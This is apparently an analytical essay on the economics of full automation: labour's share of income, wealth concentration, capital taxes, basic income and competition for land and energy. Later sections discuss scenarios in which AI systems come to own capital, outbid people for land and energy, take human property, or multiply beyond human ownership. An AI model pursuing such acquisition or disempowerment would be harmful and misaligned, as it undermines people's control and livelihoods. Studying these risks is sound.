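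Trammell also compares human work to Coca-Cola. The company decides how much Coke to make, so it can keep Coke scarce more easily than workers can keep their labour scarce. But the original Coke still fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, because rivals invented other drinks. If spending on Coke had stayed a fixed share of a growing economy, it would eventually have been large enough for a rival to profit even after spending a fortune on a substitute. Trammell expects the same for most human services, though he concedes that research may never produce a machine that people would rather watch than Lionel Messi.

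Imas and Trammell debated this in the comments under Imas's essay. Imas thinks today's rich are a good guide to future spending because they already choose between human services and a huge range of automated goods, and still favour the human ones. Trammell replied that the rich may favour human services only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made goods they would like better. A medieval Englishman with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money today.

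Imas also called singers the wrong example, since care, teaching and hospitality are much larger sectors and partly relational. Trammell accepted that the human share may have risen over time on this broader definition. But until very recently patients could only get treatment from a person, so we can't tell from spending on medicine how much they cared about the person treating them. Spending on singers is also hard to interpret, because recordings let one singer serve millions of listeners. People can listen to human voices for hours a day and still pay very few singers. The historical evidence for either side is therefore weaker than it first seems.

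### Beaches, lawsuits and goods people never tire of

Things other than human work would also be in short supply. Forethought lists raw materials, natural beaches, historical artefacts, uncrowded flight paths, patented products and inventions that nobody can mass-produce yet. Suppose people valued beaches exactly as they value human work in the example, and the supply of both was fixed. At *K* = 10, labour would then get 50% of spending instead of 99%. With nine such goods beside human work, labour would get 10%. Neither these goods nor human performances dominate the economy now. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6% of GDP.

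Contests could absorb money for a different reason. Suppose two companies are fighting over a patent worth $100 million, and the chance that each wins equals its share of all the legal work done on the case. Each does best by spending $25 million. If AI makes legal work a thousand times cheaper, each will still spend $25 million and buy a thousand times as much of it, because a company that spent less would be more likely to lose. Trammell expects similar behaviour in war, computer security, marketing and political or religious persuasion.

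Not every contest works like this. If both sides of a lawsuit had already found every useful argument, the evidence would decide the case, and extra legal work would be wasted. But if the larger force almost always won a war, even a country with an enormous army would have good reason to enlarge it.

Some people might also never get enough of certain machine-made goods. A utilitarian who wanted to create happy artificial minds could value the billionth as much as the first. Someone who cared as much about the distant future as about next year might always want to buy more years of life. Trammell also mentions research into new pleasures and changes to the brain that would let people experience more wellbeing at once.

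A single good of this type can change the result of the example. Suppose people also get ln(*M*) units of wellbeing from an amount *M* of some new machine-made good, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of *M* adds the same benefit, so doubling the quantity halves the benefit of the last unit exactly. Total spending on the good, measured as before, is therefore always 1, and

labour share = 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 1 + 10K × e^−K)

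| Other machine-made goods (*K*) | Labour share without the new good | Labour share with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 7% |
| 5 | 52% | 22% |
| 10 | 99% | 27% |
| 20 | 100% | 27% |

Labour's share levels off near 27%, no matter how much machines produce. The level depends on how strongly people want the new good. Labour would get 79% if they wanted it a tenth as much, and 3.5% if they wanted it ten times as much. Its share would fall toward zero only if the value people place on more of the good declined more slowly than logarithmic utility implies.

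The argument for a high labour share is therefore harder to support, because it requires people to get tired of nearly everything machines can make, including things nobody has invented, while one product or one arms race can make labour's share fall a long way. Trammell seems more likely to be right that the preference for human work will probably slow the long-term decline in labour's share but not reverse it. He doesn't rule out the opposite, and his argument is about the distant future, so Imas could still be right about the next few decades.

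### Status

Imas expects spending on human services to keep growing because people want status. Trammell agrees that rich people will at first compete for things in limited supply, including human work, but argues that they can also compete by owning impressive businesses. His examples are sports teams, racehorses, famous hotels, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Jeff Bezos's rocket company. In the purest form of this competition, people just try to rank higher among the world's richest.

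A strong desire for status could reduce labour's share of income, depending on how people compete for it. Hiring a large household staff pays workers, but people trying to top a list of the richest would put their money into whatever earns the highest return, which in a machine economy would be more machines. People who compete by investing also save more, so over time they would own more of the world's wealth and their tastes would have more influence on what the economy produces.

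This may not apply to people of ordinary means, who are more likely to seek admiration from friends than a place among the world's richest. They could still hire a human tailor or a private chef. But if a small number of investors owned most of the wealth, that spending would have little effect on labour's share of income.

### The hours in a day

Services performed by people usually take the customer's time as well as money. Trammell thinks this could make people refuse them even when they are free. He already considers most films not worth his time at any price. If machines offered far better entertainment, going to a human concert would mean giving up an evening of it.

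His formula for this is

utility = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^−K) + *L*

where *L* is now the fraction of the day spent with a human performer or provider, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. An hour with a person is worth 1. If machine-made entertainment is worth 0.8, people spend the whole day with other people, and if it improves to 1.2, they spend none of it with them. This switch is so abrupt because the formula assumes that the tenth hour of anything is as good as the first. Real people like a change, so they would probably divide their time and spend less and less of it on the inferior option.

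The same applies to appetite and to space at home. Someone who eats a meal cooked by a person gives up a better one cooked by a machine, and a handmade chair takes the place of a more comfortable machine-made one.

The argument is weaker for services that take no extra time. A hospital patient has to lie in bed whether a nurse or a robot looks after her, so choosing the nurse takes more of her time only if the nurse is slower. Customers can also use a lot of human work in a short time. Trammell notes that a concertgoer can hear in five minutes a song that took years to write, played by someone who practised for decades. A machine could even make almost all of a sweater and leave one stitch to a person, although Trammell doubts that many buyers would care about it.

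One reader of the Forethought essay replied that almost anyone would rather live in a world with other people than alone with machines. That is surely true, but a strong desire for human contact doesn't by itself create paid work, because people can enjoy each other's company without paying for it. Someone with more free time could see more of her friends, and time with friends would compete with human therapists and entertainers as well as with machines.

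### Missing measurements

Several of these disagreements depend on numbers that nobody has. Imas told Patel that economists lack data on the elasticity of consumer demand, which is the percentage by which people buy more of something when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity for machine-made goods as a whole is below 1, people will spend less on them as they get cheaper, as in Trammell's first table, and if it is above 1, they will spend more. Economists also need to know how the human premium changes as customers get richer.

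Existing surveys of rich and poor households can't show how much of their income people would spend on human work, because they record what people buy without showing whether a machine could have provided it equally well. Researchers could start in cities with driverless taxis, offering passengers human and driverless rides at different prices but with the same waiting time, and check whether wealthier passengers pay more for a driver. They would need to repeat the test for childcare, nursing and teaching, because results from taxis would be weak evidence about those services.

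The effect of new goods is harder to measure. One could compare households with the same purchasing power in, say, 1996 and 2026. If the later households spent a smaller fraction on services where the human provider matters, new goods would be a likely reason, because they wouldn't be any richer. The comparison would have to correct for changes in prices, age and family size.

Even good data on all of this wouldn't settle how much of their income people will spend on human work in the long run. Patel pointed out that no survey can measure demand for a product that doesn't exist yet, such as a drug designed by AI that keeps making people healthier the more of it they take. Researchers could still track whether spending moves towards new machine-made products or towards human work as automation spreads, though this would show only the current trend.

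### A small share can still mean good pay

Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, as they do in Restrepo's model. In Trammell's example, if an hour is one unit of work, an hour of human work costs the same as 0.1 units of machine-made goods at *K* = 1 and about 810 units at *K* = 10. Adding the good that people never tire of cuts labour's share from 99% to 27%, but an hour of work still buys about 810 units of the other goods, so workers could afford just as much food and furniture as before.

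In models of the near future, too, wages can rise while labour's share falls. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3. In the baseline case, where the elasticity is 2, a 10% increase in AI reduces labour's share by about 1%, from 53% to 52.5%, and the model's equations imply that wages rise by about 0.3%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) likewise estimates that further automation in the United States would lower labour's share and raise average wages. It warns that wages could still fall in some sectors and that inequality would increase, because capital is so unevenly owned.

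Trammell thinks the simplest models point to rising wages because of comparative advantage, but he can also imagine wages falling to zero if machines offered experiences so good that nobody had time for human ones. A high labour share would not guarantee good pay for most people either, because a few famous entertainers could earn most of the money spent on human work. Everyone else's wages would then shrink as a fraction of income, as they would in a standard model of full automation.

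Spending on human work also depends on how wealth is distributed. Trammell's example gives nearly everyone the same budget, so everyone can afford human work once machine-made goods are plentiful. A reader of the essay by Imas objected that a small group of rich owners couldn't use the services of everybody else. If one person in a hundred owned all the machines and only the owners had money to spend, each would have to hire 99 people to keep everyone employed. With so many people competing for those jobs, the owners could offer very low wages, even if they strongly preferred human staff.

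## How people without wages would pay for what machines make

People would still need food, power and medicine if machines made them and no producer wanted to hire people. The human and machine economies would then be like two countries that trade with each other. Machines don't care about getting a coffee from a human barista, as Patel put it to Imas and Trammell, so the human economy would buy a great deal from the machine economy and sell it almost nothing.

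### The human economy's trade deficit

Suppose people spend $60 of every $100 on one another's work and $40 on machine-made goods. The $60 becomes other people's wages. They spend it the same way, so $36 becomes wages in the next round and about $22 in the one after. After ten rounds, people have less than $1 of the original $100 left, and the rest has gone to machine firms.

To keep spending at $100 a round, people need $40 from outside the human economy. It could come from dividends on shares in machine firms, rent on land or ore that the machines use, taxes that a government pays out to people, or gifts. People who cost less than a machine could also earn wages from machine firms, up to the ceiling in Restrepo's model. Borrowing and selling assets would work only until the credit or the assets ran out. Owners of machine firms may well bring money back into the human economy by spending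 their dividends on baristas and therapists, but this depends on people owning shares in those firms.

With these spending habits, $40 of outside income supports $60 of wages. If the outside income fell to $20, wages would fall to $30. Someone with no shares could therefore live quite well from human work, as long as her customers had income from machines.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. In an American economy of $33 trillion, that 15-point drop would equal about $5 trillion a year, or nearly $15,000 per person. Total pay wouldn't have to fall, because growth in this scenario reaches 15% a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed.

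Dividends would fill little of the gap for most Americans. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1%. If the $5 trillion went to shareholders in proportion to what they own, people in the poorer half would get roughly $300 each. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

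### Growing richer while owning less

Owning shares protects people only if they keep enough of them. Suppose capital returns 10% a year and provides all income. Ordinary households start with half of it and spend 6% of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows by 4%. Patient owners start with the other half and spend only 1%, so their wealth grows by 9%. The table shows each group's wealth as a multiple of its starting wealth.

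| Year | Households' wealth | Patient owners' wealth | Households' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 25 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 24% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 74.4 | 9% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 5,529 | 0.9% |

After 50 years, households are about seven times richer and can spend seven times as much, but they own only 9% of total wealth. This is relative loss, in which people stay well off or grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute loss, they can no longer reliably get what they need to live.

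The patient owners needn't be unusually thrifty. Someone with $1 billion who spends 1% of it each year lives on $10 million, while a family with $200,000 that spends 6% lives on $12,000.

Households that invest poorly can become poorer in absolute terms, not just relative to the rest of the economy. If they spent 6% of their wealth each year and earned 7% instead of 10%, they would be only 1.6 times richer after 50 years and would own 2%. If they earned 5%, their wealth would shrink by 1% a year, or about 40% over 50 years, while the economy grew enormously. A family whose only asset is its house could easily be in this position. Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house in Kansas City plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and isn't a luxury that very rich people will compete to buy.

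In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) questions whether it is bad to become poorer only relative to others. He asks why anyone with a million dollars and a nice apartment should mind that someone else owns the Andromeda galaxy, and says he would gladly accept that if he and his family were rich and never aged. But he takes seriously the fear that great wealth turns into power. A seventyfold increase in other people's wealth would also matter to households if it raised the price of land or electricity.

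### "Capital in the 22nd Century"

Trammell and Patel's essay starts from an argument the French economist Thomas Piketty made in 2013. He said that rich people save more and earn higher returns, so wealth tends to concentrate until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks it up. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Suppose a few families own all the oases in a desert. Each family can gain by digging another well, but if they all dig, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. Owners of machinery have been in a similar position because machines have needed people to operate them.

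Full automation removes this correction because robots stay useful no matter how many there are. The essay estimates that if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at a level such as 0.95. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The highest on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Any lasting difference in saving or returns would push the coefficient above the essay's estimate.

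Trammell and Patel expect returns to differ among investors. The fastest growth often happens in young companies that only their founders, early employees and large investors can own, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. So far, founders have created new fortunes that reduced the old ones' share of total wealth. That would end if the entrepreneurs were machines that somebody owned.

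How investors handle risk also affects who ends up with the wealth. Suppose an investment either triples in a year or becomes worthless, with equal odds. It gains 50% on average, but anyone who puts in everything each year will soon have nothing. An investor who puts in a quarter of her wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash grows richer by about 6% a year in the long run. Choosing the fraction that gives the fastest long-run growth, as she does, is called the Kelly rule. The essay concludes that the world would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by this rule, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

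Very few people would need to behave this way. If patient owners began with 1% of all wealth instead of half, they would own half after about 98 years at the growth rates in the table. Imas objected to Patel that the great industrialists all died, and that they ended up building libraries because most people accumulate wealth to win admiration. But patient owners would keep gaining on ordinary households unless deaths reduced their fortunes by about three quarters every 30 years. Heirs have often lost that much, and Patel adds that before index funds a family could hardly have kept up with the economy even if it had wanted to. Longer lives and stricter family trusts would weaken both obstacles. Imas had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptional savers would be enough.

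Poor countries would also find it harder to catch up. They have grown by importing equipment that made their cheap labour more productive, but factories run by robots need little labour. Rent from natural resources makes up only about 5% of world income, so it would help a few countries much more than the rest.

### Do the conclusions follow?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that easy substitution of machines for people is far from enough to reduce labour's share of income to zero. Capital would also have to grow without limit, which happens only if the next machine always earns enough to pay savers for waiting and to cover its own loss of value. Savers might want 3% a year, and AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mainly because better models make it obsolete. The next machine would then have to earn 33% a year, for ever. If returns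 ever fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with labour still getting 30% to 50% of all income.

He is right that zero is an extreme case, and land or energy could well make returns fall. Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because if chips halve in price, savers lose money on their old chips but each dollar they save buys twice as many new ones.

Wealth could also concentrate even if the labour share stayed above zero. Albrecht assumes that all savers are equally impatient. If some would save for a return of 3% and others wanted 5%, the first group would keep adding machines until the return fell to 3%. By then the second group would rather spend its savings than keep them. The patient savers would end up with nearly all the capital, and everyone else would live on wages. Living on wages would be tolerable if labour got half of all income, but much worse if it got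 a twentieth.

Trammell and Patel disagree with their critics most about taxes. They call for a high and progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. In the example, a yearly transfer of 2.5% of wealth from patient owners to households would keep each group's share of wealth at half, if households saved the money. Both groups' wealth would then grow by 6.5% a year, and after 50 years households would be 23 times richer instead of seven. But total wealth would have grown only 23-fold instead of 41-fold, because the tax moves money from people who save nearly everything to people who save less. Trammell and Patel accept this slower growth. They would tax large inheritances in particular, since about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Mowshowitz replies that the very rich may no longer die by then.

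Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If half the return on capital is taxed, savers who insist on 4% after tax need 8% before it. Investment falls until machines are scarce enough to earn 8%, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. This is a serious argument against taxing capital while most people still live on wages, but it weakens as wages disappear. It also leaves out what the government does with the revenue, and spending it could more than make up for the lost pay.

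Economists including Tom Holden would tax consumption instead. In a note they added later, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would discourage neither work nor saving in a fully automated economy. The tax would give people an income but let ownership keep getting more concentrated.

Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes. If an investor has equal capital in two countries, earns 5% a year, and reinvests all her returns in the one with the lower tax, she will have twice as much capital there as in the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. Unlike today's factories, robot factories also wouldn't need to stay near skilled workers.

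A small tax would be enough if the aim is only to prevent absolute loss, as Mowshowitz argues. By year 50 in the example, a 0.5% tax on the patient owners' wealth would raise about six times what all the households together spent in the first year. The tax would be hard to collect from people who may by then control most of the economy.

### Could lost wages shrink the whole economy?

In the cases so far, the economy keeps growing and the only question is who owns it. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) built a model in which better technology can eventually leave everyone poorer. People live for two periods, work only in the first and care nothing about their children. Producing goods takes capital and computer code. Skilled workers either write code or join less skilled workers in providing services that machines can't (the paper's example is prayer).

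Then an invention makes code last longer. Coders' pay rises because their work will go on earning money for years. But old code does the same job as new code, so the next generation of coders has to compete with the code already written. Their pay falls and they save less. Since older people spend all their savings before they die, the economy ends up with less capital.

A simplified version of the equations shows the boom and the bust. It leaves out services, gives capital and code equal weight, and assumes that young people save half their pay. At first, code lasts one generation, and then 70% of it begins to survive into the next. All quantities are set to 100 before the change.

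| Generation | Code | Capital | Output | Pay of the young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 | 114 |
| Second | 170 | 86 | 121 | 78 |
| Third | 219 | 53 | 108 | 54 |
| Fourth | 253 | 35 | 94 | 40 |
| Long run | 333 | 12 | 63 | 20 |

Capital falls this much partly because young people put some of their savings into old code, which leaves less to invest in machines. The decline is probably steeper here than in the full model, where displaced coders can move into services.

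The result depends on how people save. As capital becomes scarce in this example, its return rises from about 3% to about 7% a year (counting a generation as 35 years). A family that cared about its descendants would respond by saving more, and Benzell and colleagues say the decline wouldn't happen if everyone did this. The decline is also less likely if the young save a lot or if code can easily replace physical capital. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff sees hardly any evidence that people in rich countries care that much about later generations. He also reports that one journal after another rejected the paper as too conjectural.

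In a widely read scenario by Citrini, office workers lose their salaries, stop spending and cause a recession. Imas accepts that many people could lose their jobs quickly. But he told Patel that the economy would shrink while technology improves only if the owners who receive the money instead reached a hard limit on what they want to buy and also refused to invest the rest. With AI that good, they would surely want to build more data centres.

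His argument is convincing against a permanent collapse in spending. A temporary slump seems easier to imagine, since owners can't build data centres as quickly as a company can dismiss people. But the argument doesn't answer *Robots Are Us*, where people spend plenty and save too little. (Kotlikoff blurs the difference when he describes the problem as people being unable to afford what robots produce.)

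Trammell and Patel's argument about patient owners is a better answer. If a few people reinvest nearly everything, capital doesn't run short, but they come to own most of it. The economy may shrink if everyone instead spends their wealth before they die, though no dynasty would take over. These two dangers depend on opposite assumptions about saving, and concentration of wealth is the more likely one because rich people save more than others.

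*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) describes another way automation could do harm. In its model, junior jobs lead to more productive ones. If machines take the junior jobs, workers earn more of their money late in life, so fewer choose careers that require long experience, and skilled people become scarce. Long-run output falls if the machines make junior work only slightly cheaper. This risk applies more to the next few decades than to full automation, when machines could do the senior jobs too.

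### Cheques or shares

A government could close the human economy's trade gap by giving people regular payments or property. A basic income pays everyone the same amount. A negative income tax guarantees a minimum income and reduces the payment as a person's other income rises. Universal basic capital gives everyone shares or other assets that produce an income.

The table compares them for roughly 270 million American adults, with a guarantee of $12,000 a year. It assumes that the negative income tax takes back 50 cents of each dollar of other income, and that shares return 10%, as in the earlier example.

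| | Basic income | Negative income tax | Universal basic capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3.2 trillion a year | Less, until other income disappears | $32 trillion, once |
| Speed | Months | Months | About 19 years if the state spends 2% of GDP a year on shares |
| How a later government could end it | Stop the payments | Stop the payments | Confiscate the shares or tax them heavily |

The negative income tax is cheaper now because someone who earns $24,000 or more gets nothing. If nobody had any other income, it would pay everyone $12,000 and cost as much as a basic income. The $32 trillion for shares is about a year of American GDP, and that amount would double if shares returned only 5%.

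Imas worries most that governments could withdraw the payments. People can now live by selling their labour whoever is in power, but people who live on a government cheque depend on the next election for their basic needs. He would rather they were ordinary shareholders with property rights. But he recognises that shares wouldn't help someone who loses her job in the next six months, whereas a negative income tax would give her a minimum income from the day it became law. He expects countries to need several schemes at once. Cheques could come first, with part of the money going into shares, so that people relied less on the cheques each year.

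People given shares could sell them and spend the money, so Trammell and Patel suggest a legal limit on how fast anyone may spend their wealth. The government would also have to choose which shares to buy. Patel asked what would happen if it gave everyone shares in Anthropic and some unknown robotics company then took over the market. Trammell answered that privately held companies make up well under 20% of the value of American companies, leaving out tiny ones, so a broad fund would still capture most of the gains. He would pay for the fund with a broad tax rather than by seizing a well-known company.

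How well a fund works also depends on who profits from AI. Electricity mostly enriched the businesses and households that used it, while much of the profit from social media went to the platforms. If AI is like electricity, Nigeria could share in the gains by buying into an ordinary global index fund. If most of the profit goes to a few private laboratories, Nigeria, or an American with a pension, will find it hard to buy a share.

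ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* likewise argues that wider ownership can narrow the gap, but that the size of the effect depends on how the ownership is designed. For example, non-voting shares that pay dividends protect people's income but give them no say in the company.

### What would keep the property safe

All these arrangements assume that courts and governments will continue to respect what people own. They already do this for owners who don't work. A retired teacher lives partly on income from companies she has never visited, and nobody takes her pension because she has stopped teaching. But the judges, police and voters who uphold her claim are people who expect to retire too, and such people might not be the ones enforcing ownership in an automated economy.

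Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's most important assumptions are unstated: that people remain the main owners, that they can still make sensible decisions among minds much better than theirs, and that the law protects property of any size forever. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a human title deed in a world of superintelligent machines to a card reading "I OWN YOU" that someone waves at the sea. Oliver Habryka adds that property hasn't survived changes of this size very well in the past.

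People could also lose their property without any theft. Jan Kulveit, commenting under Trammell and Patel's essay, expects AI systems to end up owning the capital because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and people, unlike AI systems, don't understand them well enough to buy a fair share. People would then be like the household that earns 5% while others earn 10%, with machines earning the higher return. This could happen only if AI systems could own property or control funds and companies that their human owners no longer supervised.

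Some people would give AI systems property so that they had a stake in the legal system. If the same courts protected everyone's contracts, an AI system that took a person's house would weaken its own claims to property. This is probably the best argument that property could last even among machines that don't care about people. Mowshowitz replies that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often lost their wealth to others who went on respecting property among themselves. Machines could likewise take human property while respecting each other's, since they could easily tell human owners from artificial ones.

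Trammell and Patel rely more on politics. They argue that people can have power without being useful in production, because many may still be able to do damage, perhaps with engineered viruses, even when few can do useful work. Kulveit answers that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state run by machines, and that a state that feared such an attack would have good reason to keep its population small and closely watched. His answer seems right, so threats are a poor way for people to secure their property.

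If the machines obey the law, human property is about as safe as the government that makes the law, and people have good reason to spread ownership widely while they still have the votes to do it. If the machines don't obey the law, neither shares nor a basic income would protect anyone for long. Property that machines could use more profitably than people do would be most at risk, which might include a farm or a river, while a few shares would hardly be worth taking.

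## Competition between people and machines for land, energy and water

Suppose a hectare of good farmland yields 8 tonnes of wheat a year and rents for $400, which accounts for $50 of wheat's $200 price per tonne. Then a company offers $4,000 a year to cover the field with solar panels for a data centre. If every wheat field attracts the same offer, farmers have to match it to keep the land, and wheat has to sell for $650 a tonne to cover the higher rent. Tractors, phones and furniture keep getting cheaper because robots make them. Robots can't make more land, so it goes to whoever can earn the most from it.

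People have lost land to more profitable uses before, without competition from machines. From the late eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tenant farmers because sheep farmers paid higher rents. The tenants didn't own the land, so they didn't benefit from the increase.

Food would have to become far more expensive than in the example before people with a normal income went hungry. A person who lived on nothing but wheat would need about 225 kg a year, so her annual bill would rise from $45 to $146. Rents would have to pass $400,000 a hectare before wheat used up a basic income of $12,000. Someone with no income would struggle to buy food at much lower rents.

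### Three routes to absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues describe three routes to absolute loss, in which people can't reliably get what they need to live despite being surrounded by a rich economy. In one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. In another, firms stop maintaining the supply chains people need because serving machines pays better. Goods that take a lot of resources would become expensive and later hard to find, while virtual entertainment and other things AI can produce cheaply would stay plentiful.

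In the third route, markets become too fast and complicated for people to regulate them or take part in economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm. Like the cattle, people would lose control but would not necessarily go hungry. This loss of control matters for survival because people couldn't stop the other two routes.

### Cheap goods and expensive land

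Cheaper machine-made goods make land more expensive only under certain conditions, which Song (2026) works out in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*. Suppose an economy has 100 units of energy, which households can use directly or put into machines that make goods. Households always spend as much on land as on the energy they use directly. If the machines take 60 units, households use the other 40, and land rent is also worth 40 units of energy.

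Now suppose the machines become ten times as efficient. If households buy five times as many goods, the machines need only 30 units, and land rent rises to 70. If households instead buy twelve times as many, the machines need 72 units, and rent falls to 28. Rent therefore rises only if total spending on machine-made goods falls. In Trammell's example, the same condition made human work expensive.

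Who gets to use land depends partly on who owns it. In Song's model, the share of land a person can use is a weighted average of her shares of purchasing power and land ownership. With equal weights, someone with a tenth of the average purchasing power who owns an average plot can use 55% as much land as the average person. If she owns only a tenth of an average plot, she can use 10% as much.

The model covers only land that people use for themselves, such as homes and gardens. Solar farms and factories need land too. If firms bid against households for land, cheaper machines could raise rents even while households bought more and more goods.

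### Wages below the cost of living

A shortage of land can also reduce what people earn. Matthew Barnett set out the argument for Epoch AI in January 2025, with a standard formula for output:

output = *A* × *L*^a × *K*^b × *W*^c

Here *L* is all the work done by people and machines that can fully replace them, *K* is capital, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and *c* is the fraction of income that goes to landowners. Investment can expand *L* and *K* but not *W*. So if *L* and *K* both grow *n*-fold, output grows by less than that, and the wage per unit of work falls by a factor of *n*^*c*.

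The table shows the wage as a percentage of its starting level if technology stands still.

| Growth in work and capital | Landowners get 5% of income | Landowners get 25% of income |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 79% | 32% |
| 10,000-fold | 63% | 10% |
| 100-million-fold | 40% | 1% |

Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income now. At that share, a 60% improvement in technology would offset 10,000-fold growth in labor and capital. Wages would fall much further if machines couldn't easily operate with less land, because landowners' share of income would then rise as land became scarce. The formula excludes this possibility because it keeps the share fixed.

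But workers need food, which takes land to grow. After 10,000-fold growth, an hour's wage would rent only a ten-thousandth as much land as before, whichever column applies. Whether workers could still feed themselves would depend on how little land their food needed by then.

Before the Industrial Revolution, when pay fell too low to live on, people died of hunger, workers became scarce and pay recovered. With machines, wages can stay below that level, because firms can keep adding machines as long as the machines' work covers their upkeep. If a machine that replaces a worker runs on 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses, its electricity costs 24 cents a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than almost anyone needs for food. The hardware costs extra.

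Barnett's argument holds only if machines can do every job, machines cost less to maintain than people, investment can't expand some essential resource, and technological progress eventually slows. For the last condition, he points out that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This shows technology can't offset scarcity forever, but it is very weak evidence about this century.

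Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. For the near term, he considers a different shortage, that of equipment. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American rail network would be a huge job, so machine workers could multiply faster than the equipment they need. But machines could also help build that equipment and speed up research, and he thinks wages may well hold up or rise for many years.

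Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reach a similar result with a model that adds human and machine work together and holds some resource fixed. Wages fall, and the owners of that resource collect the gains. Their basic argument assumes that invention is too slow to relieve the shortage, but not that invention has a physical limit. They recognise that if land became the bottleneck, inventors would concentrate on saving land. Workers could lose even if their wages still bought as many goods as before, because richer people would take the best places to live.

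Their bleakest version adds AI systems that nobody owns and that spend their income on copies of themselves. As these systems multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy. The human population might then shrink without anyone starving, as people had fewer children because they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for them. This version assumes much more than the others, namely that people lose or give up ownership of the machines.

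Barnett expects people to live comfortably on investments, government payments and charity despite low wages. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work) likewise predict that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply. So wages below subsistence are most dangerous to people who have no property and no dependable claim on anyone else's.

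### How much people need

A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts) of food energy. The world uses about 20 terawatts in total. If the machine economy used 80 terawatts, the energy people need from food would equal 1% of that.

People also want heating, transport and manufactured goods. At 5 kilowatts each, roughly what Western Europeans use, 8 billion people would need 40 terawatts. Machines would have to use 4,000 terawatts for human use to equal 1% of theirs. If nuclear reactors on Earth supplied this energy, the waste heat would come to about 8 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, around twice the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. People would suffer from the heat before their energy needs became negligible compared with those of machines, unless most of the machines were in space or ran on sunlight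 that would have warmed the ground anyway.

People also use more land than the figure for food energy suggests. Farming takes up about 48 million square kilometres, more than a third of the world's land, or 6,000 square metres per person. A solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. One person's farmland could therefore supply 60 kilowatts, or 600 times the energy in that person's food. All the world's farmland could supply 480 terawatts, which would give anyone who wanted enough electricity a reason to convert it to solar farms.

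Machines could first expand onto land that people barely use. Solar farms covering the Sahara would produce about 90 terawatts, more than four times what the world uses now. People could also manage with much less farmland. At a yield of 8 tonnes per hectare, about 280 square metres of wheat would supply one person's calories, so 5% of today's farmland could supply everyone's, though people would not enjoy eating only wheat.

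People's small needs protect them only if someone with resources wants to meet those needs. A government that cared even slightly about people could keep them all comfortable with about 1% of the power in a 4,000-terawatt economy. But a company that cared only about profit would compare what people and machines would pay for each field, no matter how few fields people needed.

Infrastructure owners can also easily cut off small customers by accident. If food for people made up half of a port's traffic, the owner would think hard before rebuilding the port for ore ships, but if it made up only 1%, the owner might overlook it and leave the food ships without a berth.

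### The 95% saver

Christiano replied to Critch that people who reinvest 95% of their income lose ground only slowly to rivals who reinvest 99%. If both earn the same return, the first group's wealth grows about 6,900-fold (10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99)) while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

The result depends heavily on the savings rate. The table assumes that each group is small and that everyone else reinvests 99%.

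| Income reinvested | Growth in wealth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 75% | 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Christiano puts the world's present savings rate at about 25%. People who kept saving at that rate would become ten times richer, so he is right that they needn't worry about manufactured goods. But if land remained the same fraction of total wealth, its price would rise 10,000-fold, and these people could afford only a thousandth as much of it as before. People whose share of total wealth shrinks can therefore end up with less of anything in fixed supply, even as they grow richer, if they have to buy or rent it. People who already owned their land and kept it would avoid this loss.

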